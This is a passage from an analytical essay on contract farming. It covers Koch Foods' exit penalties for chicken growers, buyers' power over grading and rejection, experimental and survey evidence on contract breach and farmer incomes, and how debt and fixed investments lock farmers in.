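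Koch paid growers with modern houses a "New House Incentive" of an extra $2,000 or so per house for each flock. A grower who left for a competitor within 10 years (later extended to 15) had to repay the last 12 months of these payments. That came to $24,000 for a grower with two houses and six flocks a year, and $56,000 for one with four houses and seven flocks. The Department estimates that this was between half and all of what many growers took home in a year after loan payments and other costs. At Koch's complex in Montgomery, Alabama, growers who left had to repay all the incentive payments they had received, which could be more than $300,000 for a grower with four houses who left after seven years.

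The Department says some growers learned about the penalty only after they had taken out the loan and finished building. Koch's forecast included the extra payments but not the possibility that a grower might have to return them. The Department also alleges that Koch looked for recruits who were young, new to the business and short of collateral, because they were more willing to borrow nearly the whole cost.

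Koch demanded the penalty from at least 14 farmers and filed nearly a dozen lawsuits in three years. It sued one married couple for $95,040. It billed another farmer seven times what the contract required, and the farmer got the amount reduced only by going to court. Some growers went back to Koch rather than fight, and others turned down better offers. The Department argues that those who stayed lost out too, because Koch had less need to compete for them.

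Koch said the penalty compensated it for the harm it suffered when growers left. This argument has some merit in principle, because a company that pays extra for new houses may be counting on years of good flocks in return, and a grower who leaves early takes that benefit to a rival.

The Department answered that Koch had lent the growers nothing towards their houses and recovered its payments with every flock. Birds in newer houses need less feed, and by Koch's own calculations in 2016 and 2017 the savings were more than seven times what it paid out. Before the scheme began, executives had noted that it "will pay for itself with better performance" and called it a "no brainer". If these figures are right, Koch had no unrecovered investment to protect. It would still have had to replace a grower who left, but that is normal for a company whose suppliers are free to leave.

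The government filed the settlement on the same day as the complaint. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2023), Koch agreed to stop collecting exit penalties, repay those it had collected and cover the legal costs of growers it had pursued. Koch also had to tell growers that the penalty clause no longer applied, leave it out of new contracts for as long as the judgment lasts and not retaliate against anyone who had helped the investigation. The court issued its final judgment on 12 February 2024, according to the department's case page for *U.S. v. Koch Foods Incorporated*.

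The settlement lets Koch recover money it has advanced to growers. Koch may make interest-free loans of up to five years for building or improving chicken houses, reduce the debt at least once a year and ask a departing grower for the balance. This is close to the protection Koch said it needed, except that Koch must lend the money first.

Growers who want to leave still have a bank loan and need to find another company with room for them. The settlement didn't change the tournament or Koch's freedom to decide how many flocks to send, and the government kept the right to bring a separate case over tournament pay.

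### Why do farmers keep signing up?

The industry's standard reply is that farmers know what they are getting into. William Roenigk of the National Chicken Council told MPR News that contract growing had been around for 50 years and that farmers knew exactly how it worked. He asked why people outside the chicken business would want to get into it if it were a bad deal.

Income figures partly support Roenigk, since growers' households earned more on average than other American households. But WATTAgNet's *Contract broiler grower incomes exceed those of other farm households* notes that the figures describe farms operating in 2011, and that incomes varied partly because of work off the farm. In Leegomonchai's survey, 73 percent of growers or their spouses had an off-farm job. A household can therefore do well even if its chicken houses earn a poor return. Chicken houses have also become larger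 and more expensive. MacDonald and Key priced a modern 25,000-square-foot house at just over $200,000, while one built to Koch's plans covers nearly 40,000 square feet and costs about $500,000.

It is less clear that new growers know what they are signing. If the allegations about Koch are true, some of its recruits hadn't seen the clause when they signed. Benny Bunting, a former grower who advises farmers in financial trouble, says the Sanderson brochure barely mentioned repairs, a tractor or hired help. He adds that new growers all expect to finish near the top of the ranking, which they can't all do.

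When a farmer signs up, even fully informed, it shows only that the deal looks attractive before the farmer builds. Companies can therefore be expected to attract a steady supply of newcomers whether they treat established growers well or badly. The number of growers nevertheless fell by 21 percent between 2002 and 2012, from 25,808 to 20,358, while production grew by almost 16 percent, according to Vukina and Zheng (2015), in *The Broiler Industry*. Farms were getting bigger, so the decline doesn't mean that growers were fleeing the business, but companies could expand without attracting many new people to it.

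Vukina and Zheng thought competition for growers was probably improving in the main chicken-producing states, which had more plants per grower than before. They were more worried about growers elsewhere. In Siler City, North Carolina, a bankrupt company closed its complex and left dozens of growers without contracts.

In a University of Delaware survey, three-quarters of the growers who replied were satisfied with their arrangement. Charles Postles, a Delaware grower who had raised chickens for 30 years, told MPR News that the tournament was fair. But the chicken industry paid for the survey, and many growers never answered it. More than half of those who did believed companies would retaliate against a farmer who raised concerns. Some of the satisfaction is surely real, but growers who expect retaliation have a reason to say they are satisfied.

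More recent reporting suggests that leaving is still difficult. *Poultry Farmers Hunting for an Off Ramp* (Nargi, 2026) describes several programmes that help growers move into other kinds of farming. Staff at two of them said they had helped only a handful of the possibly hundreds of growers who wanted to leave. Both programmes belong to groups that oppose factory farming, so they hear mostly from unhappy growers. James MacDonald, whose research found the higher household incomes, told Nargi that most growers probably earn less on the money they put into chicken houses than they would have earned in the stock market.

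After 23 years, Watts quit without another plan and took a job in a garden centre. He tried growing mushrooms in a shipping container inside one of his chicken houses, but found almost no market for them nearby. Paula and Dale Boles, also in North Carolina, had borrowed $400,000 in 2002 to build and equip two chicken houses. By late 2015 they had five other jobs between them and were behind on their mortgage. They cancelled their contract with Tyson and turned one of the houses into a greenhouse for tomatoes and peppers, but they took 20 years to pay off the loan.

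## How do buyers use rejection, and how do farmers respond?

A chicken company has little reason to refuse the birds it collects from a grower, because it already owns them. Contract crop and dairy farmers usually own what they produce until the buyer accepts it, so the buyer can refuse it, or pay less for it, on the grounds that it isn't good enough. Some of these rejections are justified, but refusing or downgrading goods that meet the standard in order to save money is called opportunistic rejection. Farmers can break a contract too, for example by side-selling, which means selling the promised crop to somebody else. Rejection is relevant to the wider argument because AI-run intermediaries also decide whose work to accept.

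### Why grading gives the buyer power

A dairy farmer pays for feed, labour and veterinary care before the milk leaves the farm. The company then tests a sample and decides what the milk is worth. The farmer can't see how much fat is in the milk and can't keep it for a week while somebody else checks, so the farmer has to accept the company's result even when it is poor.

This is a form of hold-up, but it leaves less of a trace than a price cut because the contract price stays the same and only the grade changes. To complain, a farmer has to prove what was in milk that the company has already mixed with other farmers' milk.

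Late payment gives the buyer a further advantage. Adjei (2021), in *Double Moral Hazard and Relational Contract*, surveyed farmers in Ghana who grow peppers, tomatoes and other vegetables for export and for local markets. About 95 percent of their contracts were verbal. The two sides typically agreed on the price five days before delivery, and the farmer was paid about ten days after delivery. When Adjei asked the farmers to rate possible contract terms from 1 to 5, they gave immediate payment 4.98 and a contract that a court would enforce 4.92.

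The nearest alternative market for rejected tomatoes was 65 kilometres away on average. Terms like these would make opportunistic rejection easy, though they aren't evidence that it is common.

Some buyers cut the price without disputing the grade. Souza Monteiro's *Contract breaching in agricultural markets* gives the example of Biedronka, a leading Polish food retailer, which competition authorities fined for telling suppliers about a compulsory discount after they had signed contracts and delivered the goods.

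### Was the rejection honest?

Farmers do deliver bad produce, and buyers sometimes give them little help to do better. In Adjei's survey, 79 percent of export contracts specified the seed and 78 percent specified the fertilisers and pesticides, but only 27.5 percent included a demonstration of how and when to apply them. Some crops grown without a demonstration would presumably fail an honest inspection.

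A farmer can also lose money because the buyer measures badly. Abate, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Buyers’ response to third-party quality certification*, interviewed 178 wheat traders in Ethiopia. Millers want grain that yields a lot of flour. Nearly half of the traders said they checked for this, but a proper test takes costly equipment that few if any of them use. Most judge by colour, grain size and dirt, which reveal little about flour yield, so a farmer with excellent wheat can get an ordinary price in these markets even if nobody tries to cheat.

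Random measurement errors matter less when pay rises smoothly with the reading, because high and low readings tend to cancel out over many deliveries. They do more harm when there is a pass mark. Suppose a buyer accepts only fruit with a sugar reading of 10 or more. A farmer whose fruit is always at 11 gains nothing when the meter reads 13, but loses the whole load when it reads 9.

The most direct way to distinguish carelessness from cheating is to split each sample and send half to an independent laboratory. If the buyer's readings are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, carelessness is more likely. If they are nearly always too low, the buyer may be cheating or may have a badly adjusted instrument. A badly adjusted instrument reads low all year, whereas a cheating buyer has most reason to report low readings when the market price has fallen or the processing plant has more than it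 can handle.

The rejection rate by itself is weaker evidence of dishonesty. A bumper harvest lowers the market price, which gives buyers a motive to reject produce dishonestly, but it may also leave trucks queuing outside the factory while the vegetables go soft, so honest rejections could rise at the same time. Finding out what happened to the goods can help. A buyer that pays farmers for second-grade peppers and then sells the same peppers as first-grade needs to explain why it graded them lower when it bought them.

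### When does it pay to break the contract?

Suppose a farmer has agreed to deliver 100 kilos at 10 a kilo. If the market price is 7 at harvest, the buyer owes 1,000 for a crop it could replace for 700. By rejecting the crop and buying elsewhere, it saves 300. The farmer loses the same 300 if the rejected crop can be sold for 7 a kilo. If the market price is 13 instead, the farmer can gain 300 by selling to someone else, and the buyer has to spend 300 more to replace the crop. The two sides are equally tempted to break the agreement as long as both can trade freely and neither is in debt to the other.

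A loan from the buyer upsets this balance. Suppose the buyer has supplied seed and fertiliser worth 200, which it plans to deduct from the payment. A farmer who side-sells at 13 a kilo and never repays the loan gets 500 more than under the contract. The farmer can gain from side-selling even when the market price is below the contract price. At 9 a kilo, another buyer would pay 900, while the contract would pay 800 after the deduction. A competing buyer can profitably offer this because it hasn't paid for the seed and fertiliser.

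This depends on the farmer being able to avoid repaying the loan. If the buyer can collect the debt anyway, side-selling at 13 a kilo gains the farmer only the original 300, and the loan mainly makes rejection more dangerous. Suppose the farmer has also spent 600 of their own money on the crop. If the buyer accepts it, the farmer makes 200 after repaying the loan. If the buyer rejects it and the farmer sells it for 7 a kilo, the farmer loses 100.

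A farmer with no other outlet is in a much worse position. Suppose the next market is so far away that the crop would bring only 2 a kilo after transport. The buyer can call the crop second-grade and offer 4, and the farmer will do better by accepting. The buyer saves 600 without having to find another supplier. It can do this whatever the price is in the distant market. Even at 13, the farmer can't threaten to side-sell, because the cost of transport would cancel out the difference.

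| Situation | Buyer's gain from rejecting or downgrading | Farmer's gain from side-selling |
|---|---|---|
| Market price 7, farmer can sell elsewhere | 300 | None |
| Market price 13, farmer can sell elsewhere | None | 300 |
| Market price 13, farmer also keeps a loan of 200 | None | 500 |
| Farmer would get only 2 elsewhere, buyer pays 4 | 600 | None |

A buyer can lose by having this much power, because the fewer competitors it has, the harder it is for farmers to believe its promises. In Swinnen and Vandeplas' model, a farmer who expects the buyer to cut the price at delivery sells the seed and fertiliser instead of planting, and the buyer gets no crop. Suppose the farmer could sell these inputs for 200, with no harm to their own reputation, and earn 400 from other work in the time it takes to grow the crop. The contract then has to pay at least 600. If other buyers would pay only 300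 for the finished crop, the contract buyer could cut the payment to 300, so the farmer will plant only if the buyer would lose at least 300 in reputation by doing that. If other buyers would pay 500, the contract buyer could gain only 100 from a cut, so a reputation loss of 100 would be enough to deter it.

In the same example, the buyer pays 200 of the 600 to keep the farmer from selling the inputs. If the buyer could prevent such sales by hiring a supervisor for 50, it could stop paying this premium. The farmer would then get 400, and the buyer would save a net 150. Better enforcement can therefore reduce a farmer's income when it constrains only the farmer. Independent tests of the buyer's grades constrain the buyer instead.

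More buyers would give farmers somewhere else to sell a rejected crop, but would also make side-selling easier. Swinnen and Vandeplas expect farmers with many buyers to have less to fear from cheating one of them, which may lead buyers to stop lending. VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition*, on coffee in Rwanda, similarly argues that where courts are weak, competition might improve firms' performance or damage the informal agreements they rely on. In Ghana, only about a fifth of the contracts in Adjei's survey included inputs, and people in the trade say that buyers hold them back for fear of side-selling.

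### What did dairy farmers do when they could check?

*Impact of third-party contract enforcement in agricultural markets* (Saenger, Torero and Qaim, 2014) reports a field experiment in Vietnam with small dairy farmers who sold milk under contract to a large company. The company tested the milk itself and paid less when the result was low. The researchers gave randomly chosen farmers three vouchers each. Each voucher paid for one independent analysis of the farmer's milk, which the farmer could request whenever they doubted the company's result. Farmers couldn't transfer the vouchers.

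The farmers who could have their milk checked used 12 percent more inputs and produced significantly more. Because the vouchers were assigned at random, these farmers were probably not more ambitious than the others to begin with. Three tests cover only a small fraction of a farmer's deliveries, but a company that can't predict which result a farmer will challenge has a reason to be careful with every result.

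The vouchers could have led farmers to increase their inputs whether or not the company had been underreporting quality. If it had, the vouchers would have pushed it to report better results and pay more, which would have made good feed more worthwhile. If it had been honest, the vouchers would have let farmers confirm this, which would also have given them more reason to buy feed. If the company's own results for these farmers suddenly improved just after they received the vouchers, too soon for better feed to have improved the milk, that would suggest the company had been cheating.

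But distrust could produce such a result even if the company had never cheated anyone. Suppose better feed costs a farmer 100 and makes the milk worth 150 more to the company, which has promised to pay 120 of that to the farmer. A farmer who trusts the company buys the feed and gains 20. A farmer who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company will deny that the milk improved expects to get only 90, and so doesn't buy the feed. The farmer misses out on 20 and the company on 30, although the company would have paid in full.

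An honest company in this position would benefit from paying for independent tests itself if the tests cost less than the extra milk is worth to it. The experiment involved a single company, and farmers who already trust their buyer would presumably respond less.

### What happens when both sides can cheat?

Breaches of contract between farmers and buyers are hard to count because the agreements are private and a farmer's output is hard to verify. Souza Monteiro therefore studied the problem in a laboratory at a British university, where 300 people, many of them undergraduates, played buyers and sellers. Buyers offered a price per unit for a product worth 10 to them. Sellers who accepted had to deliver at least 11 units, but they produced up to 20 and could sell the rest on an open market, where the price varied from 1 to 7. In some sessions, the buyer could also cut the agreed price by up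 to 2 after delivery. Participants played ten rounds and changed partners each time, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

Sellers earned about 12 percent less when buyers could cut the agreed price than when buyers had to keep their word. In theory, letting buyers cut the price should not change anyone's earnings, because sellers would expect the full cut and hold out for an offer that was 2 higher. But buyers raised their average offer only from 4.22 to 5.08, and then cut the price by an average of 1.79. Sellers accepted 54 percent of these contracts, compared with 70 percent when buyers had to keep their word, and side-sold more of what they produced.

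Souza Monteiro concludes that the market works better for everyone when buyers can't cut the price, but the evidence clearly shows a benefit only for sellers. Buyers earned slightly more when they could cut it, but the difference could be due to chance. They also tended to make deeper cuts when a seller had delivered more, so the sellers who delivered the most to the contract buyer had the most to lose.

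In a third set of sessions, buyers could choose before making an offer to give up the right to cut the price, and the seller would know. They kept the right 81 percent of the time, which makes sense because buyers who kept it earned an average of 77.8 units of the game's currency, while those who gave it up earned 69.2. Sellers averaged 59.9 when the buyer kept the right and 72.1 when the buyer gave it up. This suggests that schemes relying on companies to volunteer for independent tests may attract few of them. However, a company that needs the same farmers next year has more reason to accept such limits than a student buyer who will never meet the seller again.

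Kunte, Wollni and Keser (2017), in *Making it personal*, tested how much a lasting relationship reduces cheating on contracts. In their laboratory game, the company provides a loan that lets the farmer produce more. The farmer can cheat by selling to another buyer and keeping the loan, and the company can cheat by cutting the agreed price after delivery. Players broke fewer contracts when they kept the same partner for all 15 rounds than when the computer paired them at random each round. Letting the company open a two-minute online chat with the farmer once during the game didn't reduce cheating any further.

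Companies that had no lasting relationship with a farmer offered higher prices, which Kunte and colleagues call merely an "allurement". Most players also chose short-term gains over a relationship that would have paid both sides more in the long run. The prospect of dealing with each other again seems to restrain people, but less than one would expect if they simply calculated what was best for them.

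Adjei, whose thesis Souza Monteiro supervised, tested deposits in a similar game with 294 participants. Buyers could set aside part of the agreed payment in advance as a guarantee. Relatively few did, but sellers side-sold less to those buyers' competitors. The buyers who volunteered may have been more generous in other ways, which could also explain the sellers' loyalty. However, side-selling fell further when the rules made the deposit compulsory, so the deposit itself probably helped. Some side-selling may therefore be a response to the buyer's behaviour, and buyers could try to reduce it by guaranteeing part of the payment in advance.

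None of these games involved a dispute over quality, so buyers who cut the price did so openly. A real buyer who can blame the crop may find it easier to cheat, because the farmer can't be sure the complaint is false.

### Why independent grading often fails to take hold

Independent grading could protect farmers and encourage them to improve their crops, but Abate and colleagues note that attempts to introduce it among small farmers in poor countries have mostly failed. Some buyers may oppose it because they profit from the lack of information, and some farmers and buyers may distrust the graders. Abate and colleagues argue that it can fail even when everyone would benefit from it.

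An Ethiopian farmer typically brings about 50 kilos of wheat to market at a time. The trader needs 5 tonnes to fill a truck, so one load can contain wheat from a hundred such sales. Millers test quality, but they sample the trader's mixed load, so the individual farmer gets no credit for good wheat. A certificate for one bag is worth little to the trader, who will mix that bag with the others.

To sell certified wheat at a higher price, a trader has to keep it separate from other wheat. This takes extra storage or transport, more careful records and often a separate buyer. Traders will do this only if enough farmers bring certified wheat, and farmers will pay for a certificate only if they expect traders to reward it, so each side can wait indefinitely for the other. Abate and colleagues think that Ethiopian wheat markets are otherwise well suited to certification. Millers would pay more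 for good wheat, farmers can improve their crops and are willing to pay for tests, and traders compete enough to pass on some of the extra money.

In April 2022, the researchers tested the traders' side of this with a game in the traders' own warehouses. Each trader had to fill a truck with 12 units of wheat, bought from a series of imaginary farmers at 220 birr a unit for certified wheat and 200 for uncertified. Traders who paid 330 birr at the start could keep certified wheat separate and sell it for 280 a unit, while the others had to mix all their wheat and sell it for between 220 and 240, depending on its average quality.

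If 30 percent of the uncertified wheat is good, it sells for 226 birr on average and earns the trader 26 birr a unit. Certified wheat that the trader keeps separate earns 60, which is 34 more. The trader therefore needs at least ten certified units out of the twelve to recover the 330 birr. If 30 farmers come to the market and one in ten has certified wheat, the trader can expect only three certified units. If half of them have it, the trader can fill the truck with certified wheat and come out 78 birr ahead. With only 16 farmers, half would supply just eight certified units, which isn't enough to recover the 330 birr.

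More traders paid to separate the wheat when more farmers had certificates. In the larger market, raising the certified share from 10 to 30 percent increased the proportion who paid by 25 percentage points, and raising it from 30 to 50 percent added another 16. The response was weaker in the smaller market. This fits the theory that traders don't pay for separation when they expect too little certified wheat.

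But many traders played badly. About a third paid even when only 10 percent of the wheat was certified, although they could expect to lose money. When the uncertified wheat was better, traders should have been less willing to pay, but they were equally willing in the larger market and more willing in the smaller one. Abate and colleagues suspect that the game was too complicated for some of them. The game shows that traders would be slow to move first, but it doesn't show that farmers and traders in real markets are stuck waiting for each other, because the researchers decided how much wheat was certified.

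Abate and colleagues suggest that a large enough initial effort to get farmers to certify their wheat could lead traders to take part too. The Vietnamese dairy experiment didn't need such an effort because the company already tested each farmer's milk separately, so the independent laboratory only had to check the company's grade. Such checks are easiest to add where one large buyer grades every delivery, which is also where farmers are most vulnerable to cheating by the buyer.

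## Do contract farmers gain, and can they leave if they do not?

Most studies in developing countries find that contract farmers end up richer than their neighbours. They should end up poorer if buyers routinely exploited or cheated them. These findings cover many crops and countries, and are the strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of dependence on one buyer.

### How much more do contract farmers earn?

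Ton, Desiere and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of contract farming in improving smallholder income and food security*, screened more than 8,500 studies for ones that credibly compared contract farmers with similar farmers who had no contract. Only 22 had usable figures on income. These covered 26 cases of contract farming in 13 countries, including coffee in Uganda and green beans in Senegal. On average, having a contract raised income by 62 percent. Only two cases showed a loss, among Indonesian farmers growing rice for seed and Indian farmers growing marigolds, and both losses could have been due to chance.

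Ton and colleagues explain that the 62 percent average gain is too high. It includes an Indian result which suggested that contracts had raised income from chickens more than 17-fold. That estimate was so high because the comparison farmers used similar small plots for other kinds of farming that earned very little. Without it, the average gain falls to 50 percent. Minot and Sawyer put the gain from chickens in the same research at 150 percent, which shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison.

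Publication bias is a bigger problem. Results from small samples vary more by chance, so some small studies should find large gains and others small gains or losses. The least precise studies in the review mostly found large gains, which suggests that disappointing results went unpublished. Ton and colleagues estimated that seven studies were missing, added hypothetical ones to restore the balance, and got an average gain of 38 percent, with a margin of error from 23 to about 55 percent. They warn that this correction is less reliable when studies differ as much as these do.

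It also matters which income a study measures. A farmer who moves land and labour from maize to green beans earns more from beans and less from maize. Studies of income from the contracted crop alone found an average gain of 92 percent, while studies of total household income found 32 percent. The gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. Household income is the better guide to whether a family is better off, and the 32 percent is not adjusted for unpublished studies, so the true figure is probably lower.

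### Who gets a contract?

Contract farmers may have been better off before they signed. In 62 percent of the cases that Ton and colleagues reviewed, they had significantly more land or other assets than the average farmer in the area. A company chooses where to buy and which farmers to approach, and those farmers decide whether to accept. Someone who is good at growing beans is more likely to get an offer, and would probably earn more than the neighbours even without one. Simply comparing the two groups' incomes would therefore mistake the effect of the farmer's skill for an effect of the contract, a problem known as selection bias.

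Bellemare and Bloem (2018), in *Contract Farming*, reviewed the economics literature and found its attempts to separate the effect of a contract from other differences between farmers unconvincing. One common method is to find something that affects whether a farmer gets a contract but has no other effect on income. A study of Senegalese peanut farmers used a measure of the farmer's honesty. Bellemare and Bloem object that honest people might earn more anyway, perhaps because other honest people like doing business with them. A Chinese study used the distance from the village leader's farm, since village leaders helped to choose who got contracts, but the soil may also be better near that farm, which would raise income with or without a contract.

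The gains may be real, but many estimates of them depend on assumptions that researchers can rarely test.

Another weakness is that most studies look at one scheme or one small area. In *New Article*, Bellemare describes a study he did with Meemken that used nationally representative surveys from six countries. Contract farmers earned more than farmers without contracts in only some of the six countries. In most of the six, contract farmers hired more workers, but there was no sign that the gains spread to the surrounding community. The results may have been less favorable because national surveys include ordinary contracts as well as the schemes that researchers thought worth visiting. Bellemare acknowledges that the comparison still isn't as good as an experiment.

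### An experiment in Benin

The best way to deal with selection bias is to offer contracts at random. Arouna, Michler and Lokossou (2021) did this in *Contract farming and rural transformation*, working with 953 rice farmers in Benin and a private rice mill. The farmers formed groups of eight, and about three-quarters of the groups received an offer. The mill promised to pay 150 CFA francs a kilo, slightly more than the average market price in previous years. Some contracts offered only this fixed price. Others added several visits from an adviser, and a third type added both the visits and an interest-free loan of seed and fertiliser.

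After one season, the farmers with an offer had planted rice on 23 percent more land than the others and harvested 29 percent more per hectare. They earned $139, or 52 percent, more per household member. They mostly planted the extra rice on land that had been fallow or used for vegetable gardens, so they didn't have to cut back on maize or cotton.

This is good evidence that a contract can make poor farmers better off, but the size of the gain is much less certain. The margin of error on the $139 estimate runs from about $5 to $270. The researchers also had no detailed data on family labour and put no value on it, although farmers with contracts used more labour, so some of the extra income was payment for extra work.

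The simplest contract, which only fixed the price, raised yields by about as much as the full package did. It raised income by $105 per person, compared with $187 for the full package, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell the two apart. Arouna and colleagues conclude that once farmers know their price, they can solve many of their other problems themselves. If that is right, some farmers could get much of the benefit of a contract without owing the buyer anything.

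The mill was also in a weak bargaining position because it had never found enough good rice to run at full capacity, so it had good reason to keep its farmers happy. Farmers with contracts still kept about 40 percent of their harvest for food and seed, and they could go back to growing rice without a contract the next year. One season with such a buyer can't show what happens once farmers depend on it.

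### What happened to the schemes that failed?

Bellemare and Bloem describe an earlier trial in Kenya that offered randomly chosen groups of farmers help with growing crops for export. Farmers who were new to export crops earned significantly more. A year after the experiment ended, the exporter stopped buying from them because it was too difficult to get them properly certified, so a researcher who arrived then would have found no scheme to study.

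All 22 studies in the review by Ton and colleagues covered schemes that had already been running for some time, which produces survivor bias because schemes that collapsed early are left out. According to *What can we truly learn from impact studies?* (Ton 2018), many schemes collapse in their first few years, while the company and the farmers are still learning to trust each other and working out the terms. Minot and Sawyer also report a high failure rate, especially in Kenya, where schemes regularly collapse and new ones replace them.

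In an invented example, ten companies each sign up 100 farmers. Four of the schemes collapse, and their farmers lose 20 percent of a normal year's income on crops that nobody collects. In the six schemes that survive, a quarter of the farmers also lose 20 percent and drop out, while the rest gain 40 percent.

| Farmers | Number | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in a surviving scheme | 450 | +40% |
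| Left a surviving scheme | 150 | −20% |
| Joined a scheme that collapsed | 400 | −20% |
| Everyone who signed up | 1,000 | +7% |

A researcher who interviews the farmers under contract a few years later will find a gain of 40 percent. But the average gain for everyone who signed up is only 7 percent, and more than half of them lost money.

Bellemare and Bloem caution against making too much of this. They think studies of contract farming are meant to measure the effect of a contract that both sides carry out, and for that purpose the 40 percent figure is correct. But the 7 percent figure is more useful to a farmer deciding whether to sign or a government deciding whether to promote contract farming, because neither knows whether the scheme will last.

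The 40 percent figure is also more misleading the longer the losses last. If the losers go back to their old crops after one bad year while the winners keep gaining for five, the average gain among everyone who signed up is about 16 percent a year over the five years. If the losers have planted trees or taken out loans and go on losing 20 percent every year, the average stays at 7 percent. Survivor bias therefore distorts the estimates less where farmers can leave easily.

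### Do farmers gain because they can leave?

Ton and colleagues suggest that lasting schemes pay so well because farmers who sign a contract give up some freedom to decide how to farm and whom to sell to, and want a good deal more money in return. In every case in the review except Indonesian oil palm, farmers who didn't get it could opt out. A company that paid too little would lose its farmers and have to improve its offer or close. Ton and colleagues therefore think contracts are unlikely to harm farmers who are free to leave.

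This is a good argument, but it makes the income studies a poor guide to what happens when farmers can't leave, and there isn't much evidence about that. In the Indonesian oil palm scheme, the estimated gain was 24 percent, well below the average, and could have been due to chance. Bellemare and Bloem mention a compulsory scheme in Ethiopia whose members had lower incomes and fewer assets than similar farmers. Both results fit the argument, though a scheme that has to force farmers to join may be a bad one in other ways too.

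Ton and colleagues also found that among annual crops, large income gains seemed to require a price above the local market's, particularly where farmers dealt with the company directly rather than through a cooperative. This would make sense if companies have to outbid the market for farmers who can plant something else next year. The Indian marigold growers, however, appear to have earned only about half what they could have earned without a contract. That estimate is very imprecise, but if it is anywhere near right, farmers don't always leave a bad contract quickly.

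More recent evidence from Uganda suggests that farmers gain when buyers compete for their crops. Abate, Mugabo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Local Procurement for Food Aid Foster Market Development?*, studied a large institutional buyer that in 2021 began to require at least 20 percent of its maize to come directly from small farmers. The buyer deals only with wholesalers, who pass the requirement on to the traders who visit farms. In the four districts where it operated, farmers got 5 to 6 percent more for their maize than farmers in two similar districts without it, while the traders got about 7 percent less when they resold it. The large buyer seems to have attracted more traders, who then had to bid against each other.

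The buyer chose which districts to operate in, so other differences between districts could explain some of the gap. The researchers found no clear improvement in farmers' living standards, and farmers who didn't sell to the buyer's network may have received lower prices. A gain of 5 or 6 percent is small compared with the gains in the contract farming studies, but farmers didn't have to sign a contract to get it.

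### Why do farmers leave?

Narayanan (2013), in *Smallholder attrition in contract farming schemes in India*, studied farmers who left five schemes in southern India, which covered cotton, gherkins, papayas, marigolds and chickens. Leaving was widespread, and poorer farmers from marginalised groups were more likely to go. Some chose to leave. In other cases the company dropped them because they couldn't deliver the required quality, or treated them in a way that drove them out. A simple dropout rate would therefore combine farmers who may have quit for something better with farmers who lost a buyer because the company dropped them.

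Leaving a contract can be a sign of success. Minot and Sawyer cite research on Indian chicken growers who used contracts to learn the trade, then left to work independently. Studies of chicken growers in Indonesia and squash growers in Costa Rica suggest something similar. American chicken growers have little chance of working independently, since nearly all of the country's meat chickens come from contract farms.

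Sometimes the buyer leaves. Del Monte stopped buying pineapples from contract farmers in Kenya and grew them on its own plantation. In Senegal, exporters of green beans switched from small contract farmers to large ones. The small farmers may have been free to leave, but that freedom wouldn't have helped them keep the contract.

Researchers know little about how farmers fare afterwards, because few studies follow the same people over time. Bellemare and Bloem knew of only four that did, and only one looked at farmers' welfare.

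Farmers who stay aren't always satisfied either. In *Smallholder farmers' dissatisfaction with contract schemes in spite of economic benefits*, Ruml and Qaim (2020) studied oil palm farmers in Ghana whose contract provided them with inputs. They found that the contract increased the farmers' yields and incomes, but most of the farmers regretted joining and would have left if they could.

The farmers didn't understand all the details of the contract, and many suspected the company of cheating, for example when it weighed their fruit. Farmers with such suspicions were more likely to want to leave, according to Ruml and Qaim. The suspicions may have been wrong, and farmers who already wanted to leave for other reasons may have become more suspicious of the company. Either way, farmers who would lose a plantation by leaving may stay without being coerced, even if they are not better off with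 the contract. This is a problem for the common argument in economics, also made by Bellemare and Bloem, that farmers who keep renewing a contract must be better off with it unless someone is coercing them.

Bellemare and Bloem also describe a study in which Senegalese farmers with contracts reported being happier than those without. The difference held for mango growers but not for green bean growers, and the researchers may not have ruled out that happier people were more likely to get contracts.

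### Trees, buildings and debts

A rice farmer who regrets a contract can plant for another buyer next season, but a rubber farmer may wait seven years for the trees to mature, often on credit from the buyer. If no other buyer is in reach by then, the trees are a relationship-specific investment, just as a chicken house is. Minot and Sawyer warn that farmers who plant tree crops can get locked into an arrangement that doesn't benefit them. But without a contract, many would be reluctant to plant at all, because they couldn't be sure anyone would buy the crop.

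Farmers can change buyers more easily with some tree crops than with others. Tea leaves spoil quickly and have to go to a factory, which is expensive to build, so a tea farmer may have only one buyer. Coffee beans keep once they are dry, and small traders and cooperatives can process them. In the review by Ton and colleagues, the gain from a contract was 92 percent for Ugandan coffee and only 4 percent for Vietnamese tea. We would expect such a difference if buyers pay more to farmers who have alternatives. But each figure comes from only one study, and Minot and Sawyer list earlier research that put the gain from Vietnamese tea at 40 percent.

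Debt can keep even a farmer who grows annual crops from leaving a buyer. Suppose a farmer gets seed and fertiliser worth 200 on credit from the buyer each season and grows a crop worth 600. The buyer deducts the 200 and pays the remaining 400. One year the rains fail and the crop is worth only 120, so the buyer pays nothing and the farmer still owes 80. Another buyer offers 660 for a normal crop but gives no credit.

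To switch, the farmer needs 280 before planting: 80 to clear the debt and 200 for seed and fertiliser. Under the old contract, the farmer would owe the same 280, but only after the next harvest. A farmer with savings can switch and earn 60 more every season, but one without savings has to stay unless a bank or a relative will lend the money. Before the Benin experiment, 78 percent of the farmers in it said they had no access to credit.

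In this example the buyer has done nothing wrong. It lent to a farmer whom banks wouldn't lend to, and it took a loss when the rains failed. But it can now pay up to 60 less than its competitor and still keep the farmer. A dishonest buyer could also make the debt last longer by recording a lower weight or grade for the crop.

Measures that make lending safer can also make it harder for farmers to leave. When Benin opened its cotton market to competition, the government set up a clearing house to track which farmers had received inputs on credit. This made it easier to punish farmers who sold to a rival and rivals who knowingly bought from them. According to Minot and Sawyer, this preserved the credit system. Several other African countries, including Ghana and Mozambique, give cotton companies local monopolies. These monopolies also make loans easier to collect, but they leave farmers with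 only one buyer.

Debts secured on land are the most dangerous. *Twenty-five years of Living Under Contract* (Vicol, Fold and colleagues, 2021) reports that oil palm farmers in the Philippines have lost land they had put up as collateral for production loans. An American chicken grower who stops raising birds similarly risks losing the farm to the bank, even without the penalties that Koch Foods charged for leaving. Farmers who lose their land as well as their contract may be unable to go back to what they did before.

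### Can farmers earn more and lose control?

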